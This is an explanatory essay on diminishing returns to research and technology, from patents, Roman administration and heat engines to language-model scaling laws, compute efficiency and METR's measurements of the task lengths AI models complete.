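In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it got 4.6% more. Both increases are well below 10%, so a company still gets diminishing returns from expanding its research at any given time, but they have become less severe.

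The link between patents and growth also persisted. In 1977–1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. The decline, from the early 1990s onwards, was in the growth that patents did not account for.

These results are consistent with the falling research productivity in the table, because Fort and colleagues measure patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose a company with 100 patents adds 10 a year. Later it has 1,000 patents and twice as many researchers, who add 20 a year. Each researcher produces as many patents as before, but the stock of patents now grows by 2% a year instead of 10%.

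The two studies disagree about the explanation. Fort and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that companies may benefit less from each other's ideas than they used to, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets more firmly. Its example is better seeds that farmers don't buy, so yields stall even though the research succeeded.

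That might explain some of the results for crops and companies, but it can't explain why each doubling of chip density took more researchers, because a chip's density doesn't depend on how well it sells.

Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. American courts made software easier to patent in the 1990s, which probably helped raise the number of patents per dollar. Asterisk reports that an earlier version of the study had mixed results on quality, finding more breakthroughs per dollar but a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent. Fort and colleagues make a good case that American companies haven't run short of patentable inventions, but a patent may be worth less to the economy than it used to be.

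### The cost of the Roman Empire

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that diminishing returns can bring down whole societies. He developed the argument in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006).

When a society has a problem, such as an invasion or a food shortage, it usually responds by becoming more complex. It adds officials, specialists, soldiers or rules, and has to pay for them every year. People choose cheap and effective solutions first, so later problems cost more to solve. Eventually added complexity costs more than it is worth, and a society that has spent its reserves can't cope with the next shock. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, as when an empire breaks up into small, simple states.

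Rome is his main example. Conquest paid best at the beginning, when the Romans seized wealth that other peoples had built up over generations. After that, they had to govern and defend each province using yearly taxes on its harvests. The taxes barely covered ordinary costs, so in AD 64, when Nero needed money for a war and for rebuilding Rome after the great fire, he reduced the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93%. Later emperors kept reducing it until the coins were worthless.

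Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly collapsed, with 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by doubling the army and enlarging the government. They raised taxes, dictated people's occupations and made whole villages liable for their members' taxes. Tainter stresses that these measures brought no new territory or wealth and only preserved what the empire already had. Peasants abandoned poorer land, the population failed to recover from plagues, and in 476 unpaid Germanic troops overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

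Many historians explain Rome's fall differently. Archaeological surveys have found prosperous farming in much of the fourth-century empire, at a time when taxes were supposedly ruining it. In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), the historian Peter Heather puts more weight on outside attacks. The Huns drove other peoples across the frontier, and in 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and the western government lost some of its richest provinces.

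The eastern half of the empire is also hard for Tainter to explain, because it had much the same government and army but survived. He could answer that the East was richer and could afford them, but then wealth would mostly explain why only the East survived.

Some archaeologists question the idea of collapse itself. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, several contributors argue that people usually adapt and carry on after a state breaks up. This objection matters less for Tainter because he is writing about political organisation. A more serious problem is that nobody knows what an additional Roman legion or tax collector achieved, so nobody can measure whether the marginal return fell. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) builds a mathematical model around his idea, but still describes the causes of collapse as an "unresolved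 debate".

Tainter doesn't think collapse is inevitable. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, lost its richest provinces to the Arabs. By his account, it cut soldiers' pay, gave them land to support themselves and simplified its government. It later recovered and nearly doubled in size. Western European states kept adding complexity and supported it with resources from colonies and then with fossil fuels.

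His modern evidence has problems too. He reports that the productivity of American health care, measured as life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health, fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. People would live for some years without any health care, so this index falls as spending rises even if every additional dollar does as much good as the last. The index measures the average return on health spending and is weak evidence about the marginal return.

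*Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) used American patent records to test whether invention was becoming less productive. According to Utah State University, Tainter and his colleagues found that research teams had grown considerably since the mid-1970s while the number of patents per inventor had fallen. *Extensive growth of inventions* (2024) found the same decline in nearly 7 million patents from 1976 to 2018, including in new fields such as biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

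Fort and colleagues found patents per dollar rising over much of the same period. Both trends are possible if patents list more people over time and each person spends less of their time on the patent. Dollars are probably the better measure of input, because an inventor who contributed for a week counts the same in these records as one who worked for years.

### Telephones and video recorders

Returns can also increase for a long time. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Ten users can form 45 pairs and 20 users can form 190, so doubling the users more than quadruples the possible connections. Economists call this a network effect. The network's value rises more slowly than the number of pairs, because most people call only a few others, but each new user still makes it more useful to the rest.

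In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed how such increasing returns can decide which technology wins. Suppose two new products compete, and half the customers slightly prefer one while half slightly prefer the other. Every sale makes a product more attractive to later buyers, because shops stock more accessories for it and more people know how to repair it. If several people who prefer the same product happen to buy early, its lead can outweigh the preferences of those who favour the other, and from then on everyone buys it. VHS video recorders beat Betamax in roughly this way, because shops stocked more VHS films as more people owned VHS recorders.

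These returns come from adding users, not from doing more research. A network can become more valuable while its engineers find it harder to improve the equipment. The growth also ends when nearly everyone has joined.

### A cheaper way to read DNA

A new method can greatly speed up progress, as it did in DNA sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001.

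| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Time taken to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | About 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2010 | $7.1 million | $47,000 | About 4 months |
| January 2010 to May 2022 | $47,000 | $525 | About 23 months |

Until 2007 the institute's laboratories mostly used a method Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. Their machines read about a hundred DNA fragments at a time. The new machines fixed millions of fragments to a surface and read them all at once, so one run produced far more data for a similar amount of work.

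The fall was sudden partly because of when the laboratories switched to these machines, the first of which had gone on sale in 2005. After the switch, costs fell at about the old rate again. The institute doesn't report how much research each fall took, so we can't tell from its figures whether returns to research effort rose. The figures do show that a decade of slow progress with one method is weak evidence about the next.

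### From Newcomen to combined cycles

Heat engines have a much longer record. They burn fuel and turn part of the heat into motion, and their efficiency is the share of the heat they convert. These are approximate efficiencies for good engines of each type.

| Method | Period | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 to 1770s | 0.5% to 1% |
| Watt's engine with a separate condenser | 1770s to 1800 | 2% to 4% |
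| High-pressure Cornish engines | 1810s to 1840s | 4% to 10% |
| Steam turbines | 1884 to today | 2% to just under 50% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 1970s to today | 40% to 64% |

Thomas Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, and air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine wasted most of its heat rewarming the cylinder for every stroke. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency by adjusting its proportions, but he couldn't avoid this waste. James Watt avoided it by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Cornish engineers then used steam at higher pressure.

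Steam turbines, in which steam spins a set of blades, started out far less efficient than the piston engines they replaced. Charles Parsons's first one, from 1884, was about 2% efficient. The best turbine plants reached about 40% around 1960 and gained less than ten percentage points over the next six decades. Hotter steam would raise efficiency, but it weakens and corrodes the steel.

Combined-cycle plants got around this by using the heat twice. A gas turbine turns about 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and its hot exhaust then makes steam for a second turbine. If the steam turbine converts 37% of the remaining 57%, the plant reaches 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.37, or about 64%.

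All these engines share a ceiling, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824. In modern form it is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With cooling water at 30°C, the limit is 19% for steam at 100°C, 65% for steam at 600°C and 84% for gas at 1,600°C. Engineers raised the limit by making engines hotter, but it can never reach 100%.

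Engineers often draw a history like this as a series of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly while people learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit, and a better method takes over. New methods kept efficiency rising for three centuries, and it doubled seven times between Newcomen's engine and the best modern plants. No future heat engine can double it again, because that would take it to 128%.

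### Drawing the boundary

Whether a technology slows depends partly on what one counts as the same technology. Steam turbines have improved little since 1960, but heat engines as a group have kept improving. Someone studying only Sanger's method would miss the sudden fall in sequencing costs. Learned weather models could likewise count as an improvement in forecasting or as a new technology with its own curve.

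People usually draw the boundaries between technologies afterwards, when they know which new method succeeded. This makes replacing a slowing technology look easier than it was. IBM spent more than a decade trying to build a computer from superconducting switches, which promised to be much faster than ordinary transistors, and largely gave up in 1983. Histories of computing rarely count the project as a failed successor to the transistor.

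Researchers need decades of data to fit a curve, and by then engineers have had decades to make the easy improvements. Young technologies that are still improving quickly don't have such long records, so a collection of long records will make slowing look more common than it is. But technologies that stall within a few years seldom get long records either, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

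Measuring the whole economy avoids most of these choices, because it includes old technologies, new ones and failures. Economic growth has sped up over thousands of years. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online essay, points out that if the difficulty of finding ideas were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. But far more people now look for ideas, and they have much better tools. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate, which will be difficult if its population stops growing.

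## What more computing buys in language models

Language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing, but each improvement takes far more computing than the last.

### Guessing the next token

A language model is a neural network with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The number of calculations this takes, called compute, is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

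The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6. Even a perfect model couldn't reach zero, because people can continue most sentences in several ways.

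The scaling law for language models is

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited compute. K and κ are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) derives this from a formula for the loss in which one term falls as the number of parameters to the power −α and another falls as the number of training tokens to the power −β. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, and the best division gives κ = αβ/(α + β). With the typical values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, κ is about 0.15.

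The next table uses a version from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), with E = 1.7, K = 1,070 and κ = 0.155.

| Training compute (calculations) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.21 | 2.91 | – |
| 10^21 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 21% |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 13% |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 7% |
| 10^27 | 0.07 | 1.77 | 4% |

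Each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half. The total loss falls by less each time, because a growing share of it is irreducible. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train.

### Exponents from 0.05 to 0.21

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020, with a compute exponent of 0.05. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion, using roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Their compute exponent was about 0.15.

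Kaplan's exponent applies to the total loss, because his formula has no irreducible loss, while Hoffmann's applies only to the reducible part. In the table above, the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.155 throughout, but the total loss falls as if its exponent were 0.05 between 10^19 and 10^21, and below 0.02 between 10^23 and 10^25.

Newer studies also get smaller exponents when they leave out the irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) lists published exponents between 0.048 and 0.056 from 2025 studies that left it out. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov included the irreducible loss in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). They got 0.16 and 0.18 from Hoffmann's data with two methods, and 0.21 from small models of their own.

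Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute.

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss | Fall in the loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1 million times | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 0.155 | About 90 times | 30% |
| 0.21 | About 27 times | 38% |

In the first row the formula has no irreducible part, so the million-fold increase halves the total loss.

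Nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly, so the exponent is uncertain. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted the same training runs with different limits on the irreducible loss, the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. A formula with two power laws fitted better, one with an exponent of about 0.2 that mattered most in small runs and the other with an exponent of only 0.03. Some of the loss that looks irreducible may therefore be falling very slowly.

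### Solar panels and bacteria

Solar panel prices have an exponent of about 0.43, so halving the price takes about five times as much cumulative production. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria has an exponent of about 0.1, close to some of the exponents for language models. This similarity doesn't show that language models and bacteria slow down for the same reason.

But the exponent depends heavily on what people measure. Between generations 10,000 and 60,000, the power law for the bacteria's fitness rises from 1.46 to 1.72, which gives an exponent of about 0.09. The gain over the ancestor rises from 0.46 to 0.72, which gives an exponent of about 0.25. Subtracting the irreducible loss raises the exponent for language models in the same way. The price of a solar panel, the growth rate of a bacterium and the logarithm of a probability have no common unit, so a match between their exponents could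 easily be a coincidence.

The causes also seem to differ. The bacteria's fitness gains slow partly because mutations help fitter cells less, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. One theory of scaling laws is that a model learns common skills first and rare ones later, much as testers find frequent software faults first. If the skills' frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. In another theory, the exponent depends on the number of independent dimensions in the data.

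Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a model's loss can follow a power law when its training data contain none. They trained small models to predict random walks through a network of 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links, with no power law in either the network or the walks. The loss still fell as a power law of both model size and the amount of data. Researchers therefore can't yet explain the exponents of language models with confidence, let alone show that they share a cause with those of bacteria.

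### A twentieth power

The philosopher Toby Ord described AI scaling as both impressive and unimpressive in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical if its compute requirements grow that steeply. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord points out that people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a noticeable improvement in almost any field.

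With Hoffmann's exponent, each of those steps would have cut the reducible loss by about 48%. Each step would still have taken the same amount of computing, even though a 48% cut sounds better than a 20th power.

Ord argues that progress has been fast over time but poor for the resources used. He doesn't conclude that companies were foolish to scale. They had a lot of room to increase spending, and a model that could do much of the world's work would be worth an enormous amount. Revenue might also grow much faster than accuracy.

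In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) call exponents between 0.05 and 0.1 unsustainable, mainly because of the energy required. They compare language models with methods for solving equations on a computer. A typical grid method needs about 1.4 times as many grid points to halve its error. Random sampling needs four times as many samples, which is usually considered a poor rate. A language model with an exponent of 0.1 needs 1,024 times the resources to halve its error.

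They also answer the objection that such low exponents come from ignoring the irreducible loss. In their example, the true exponent is a third and the irreducible loss is only 1% of the starting loss. After the input grows about a millionfold, the irreducible loss makes up half of what remains, and further increases in input hardly change the total.

The arithmetic is correct, and the last rows of the first table show the same effect. But it weakens the comparison with solving equations, where the error can in principle reach zero. If the irreducible loss comes from the unpredictability of text, a model close to that loss has learned nearly everything it can from its training text about predicting the next token. Whether scaling is sustainable also depends on the price of compute and the value of a better model, which the exponent doesn't include.

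Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, predicts that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, will almost stop rising as compute grows. In his projection, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 calculations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27.

This is weaker evidence. Shukla anchored the curve to just two models. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size. That is larger than the compute exponent should be, which probably makes the curve flatten too early. Any score out of 100 also has to flatten eventually, however much the models improve.

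### Cheaper compute

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed scaling since its early days, replies in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have always diminished. He thinks "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict. This is a good reply to anyone who presents a flattening curve as news, because Kaplan's formula already predicted the flattening. But it doesn't address Ord's argument, because Ord accepts the formula and objects to the cost.

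Lu has a better answer to the cost problem, which is that the C in the scaling law counts calculations, and each calculation keeps taking less money and energy. In one estimate he cites, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, halving about every three months. Lu thinks scaling can continue only if such gains keep coming, so he agrees with the sceptics about what would happen without them.

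Gundlach and colleagues use rates from the years up to the early 2020s. Each year, hardware gave 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and better algorithms made each calculation 2.8 times as effective. A developer with constant spending would get 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. With an exponent of 0.155, its reducible loss would fall by 19% a year and halve about every 3.3 years. The largest developers also increased their spending about 3.6-fold a year, which would halve their reducible loss every 1.7 years. As with chips and weather forecasts, exponential growth in the input can hide diminishing returns.

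Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each point on the curve but leave its exponent unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues found some support for this. They compared five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW, the standard optimiser, needed up to 40% more compute to match their new method, but the exponent that mattered most at large scale was between 0.029 and 0.030 for all five.

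Other improvements may change the exponent. A 2025 study in Ferbach's survey raised it from 0.051 to 0.056 with a better way of setting up a model before training. With the higher exponent, halving the total loss would take about 240,000 times the compute instead of 800,000 times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which would also raise the exponent. Such small differences are hard to detect in practice, but they have a large effect when compute grows by many orders of magnitude.

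### GPT-4.5

GPT-4's loss was no higher than the scaling law predicted. OpenAI accurately forecast its final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Ferbach and colleagues read the data off OpenAI's published chart and found that a power law with an irreducible loss fitted almost perfectly over about ten orders of magnitude of compute.

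The doubts grew with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after training it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Hoffmann's exponent implies that its reducible loss should have been about 30% lower than GPT-4's. OpenAI hasn't published the loss, so outsiders can't check this.

In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4.5 answered 71% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 54% for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 80%. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

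This shows that a tenfold increase in training compute had become a poor investment compared with the alternative, but not that the scaling law had failed. The loss can follow the curve exactly while each further reduction becomes less useful. For example, a company that has already trained on most good books may have only worse text left to add, and the loss counts a better guess at the next word of an internet comment as much as a better guess at the next word of a physics textbook.

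Companies changed their spending accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's leading model nearly three years after GPT-4 used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly came from work done after a model's initial training, although more initial training still helped.

### Practice and longer answers

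Much of the newer spending goes to reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way can also use more compute on each question by writing long chains of reasoning before answering.

OpenAI published an early measurement with its o1 model in September 2024. The model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose roughly logarithmically with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer. The measurement covers only one model and one test.

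A simpler way to spend compute on a question is to let the model try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues report that the share of questions solved often fits

share solved = e^(−a × k^(−b))

where k is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive constants. Suppose a model solves 20% of the questions with one attempt and b is 0.3. It then solves 45% with ten attempts, 67% with 100 and 82% with 1,000.

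These returns diminish partly because some questions are much harder than others. If the model had a 20% chance of solving each question on every attempt, ten attempts would solve about 89% of them. In a real test, the first attempts solve the easy questions and leave the hard ones, just as early software testing leaves the rare faults. The two curves have a common mathematical cause, since both average over chances of very different sizes. Repeated attempts also require a reliable way to check answers, which exists for many programming tasks but not for most essays.

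More compute per question can stop helping. Fogelson and colleagues cite work on board games in which a program's playing strength eventually levelled off as it searched longer before each move. They also report that longer reasoning brings sharply diminishing gains in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question, whereas a company pays for training only once.

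Lu notes that researchers haven't agreed on a formula for either reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues use one proposal, in which doubling the training compute and halving the reasoning compute leaves performance unchanged. Extra reasoning would then have the same diminishing returns as extra training. But they are unsure whether their results apply to models that learn from their own attempts, because such models can acquire skills that people never wrote down. The irreducible loss of human text doesn't limit how well a model can prove theorems.

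The gains so far have been large. Bengio and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped most with complex problems in mathematics, software and science, and that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Rich and poor developers

Diminishing returns could help developers with little money. Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer that spends $1,000 on each new model with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its budget about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The next table shows their reducible losses, starting from 10^20 calculations.

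| Years | Rich developer's budget | Poor developer's reducible loss | Rich developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 9 | $95 million | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer ends up spending 4.3 million times as much. The rich developer has almost no reducible loss left, while the poor developer keeps catching up. With an exponent close to Kaplan's, the gap would take nine or ten years to peak.

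The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen.

A small gap in loss may also matter more than it looks. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three original authors, showed in 2026 that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score. On a measure without a ceiling, it generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises from 4.05 to just 4.13 as compute grows from 10^25 to 10^27 calculations.

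Chess programs show the difference between abilities that have a ceiling and abilities that don't. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a more powerful computer is hardly any better at beating people. But the more powerful computer can still beat the phone, and its lead in playing strength may keep growing. Similarly, limits on chip exports would only delay a rival's progress on abilities with a ceiling, but could preserve a lasting gap in abilities that have no ceiling.

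Gundlach's calculation assumes that everyone gets the same improved algorithms at the same time. If the largest companies keep theirs secret, the poor developer's loss will fall more slowly and the gap will take longer to close.

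## Whether the other cases predict slower AI progress

Many people expect AI progress to slow because they think AI resembles the many other technologies that made large gains early and smaller ones later, as further improvement became harder.

The economist Scott Sumner made a version of this argument on Econlib in November 2024. When he was a graduate student, a new theory of how people form expectations had recently changed macroeconomics. A professor told him it would lead to much better models, but Sumner thinks most of the useful results had already appeared by then. He suspected that language models would also run into severe diminishing returns. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks probably wouldn't know even twice as much after reading 100. He still thought AI would transform the economy, and concluded only that superintelligence might arrive more slowly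 than some of its proponents expect.

Falling returns alone don't slow progress, and didn't in chips or weather forecasting. To predict slower AI progress, one also has to assume that the input to AI will stop growing fast enough to make up for falling returns.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth hasn't stopped yet, but it has to end eventually, because AI would otherwise cost more than the whole economy produces. We can't predict when from the history of wheat or antibiotics, since the timing depends on investors, electricity and what people will pay for better models.

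### From 69 steps to 693

Small gains in accuracy can also produce large gains in what a model can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the model completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it completes half the time:

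t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly change its score on a test of single questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Going from one step to two takes 21 percentage points, and going from 64 steps to 128 takes about half a point.

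In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same reasoning to argue that language models were doomed, because their errors accumulate over a long answer. The formula supports his pessimism if accuracy stays the same, but continued gains in accuracy would support Sinha's optimism.

The formula explains how task length can grow substantially while a test score flattens, but that growth could still require a great deal of compute. When errors are rare, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so tasks ten times as long require a tenth of the errors. Nobody has established how the error rate changes with compute. If it fell as fast as the reducible loss does under Hoffmann's scaling law, ten times the compute would make tasks only 1.4 times as long, and tasks ten times as long would take nearly 3 million times the compute.

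Sinha and colleagues then ran an experiment that separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones. However, no model family had more than four sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

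The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. Even with no wrong answers in the record, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, because they handle long inputs less well. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes they made. Very large models could handle the length, but wrong answers in the record still led them to make more mistakes. Wrong answers didn't have this effect on models trained to reason before answering.

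Reasoning also helped when the models had to add up many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while the large model DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without reasoning.

So neither assumption behind the formula quite holds. The tasks a model can complete are shorter than the formula predicts if its mistakes cause more mistakes, and can be longer if it notices and repairs them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed trouble recovering from basic errors in longer work among the weaknesses of leading systems.

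Stronger evidence against independent errors comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

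METR runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, but METR found that two thirds did. Many failures therefore seem to come from skills the model lacks, so reducing random slips wouldn't fix them.

### Predictions from 2023 and 2024

Some forecasts of diminishing returns are now old enough to check. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used OpenAI's published data to project what share of a set of programming problems larger versions of GPT-4 would solve. A model costing $10 million to train would solve 64%, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model about 80%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%.

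A system that used GPT-4 more cleverly had already set a record of 94.4% on those problems. Lohn pointed this out himself and concluded that researchers' ingenuity could achieve more than very large investments.

He also thought that growth in training compute was slowing for the largest models. The gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He was largely right about OpenAI, whose leading model nearly three years later had used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4, but the models kept improving despite the slowdown.

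Doubts arose again in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. Sumner quoted the report in his essay. Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that subtle gains would be no surprise if the new model had used only ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Orion turned out to be GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much. The report was accurate about that model, but it was a poor predictor of AI progress over the next two years.

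METR's measurements show how much longer the tasks became.

| Model | Measurement published | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The last row comes from METR's newest and longest set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled every six and a half months on average, so progress on this measure has sped up.

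Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

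The individual estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it used at the time, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated. METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large improvement in 13 months, though the model still failed at most of the projects.

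Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

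### What compute bought and what methods bought

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better methods and the rest to more compute, using an estimate from a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. Time horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. On this estimate, better methods alone would have increased them 2.4-fold a year, and more compute alone 2.8-fold.

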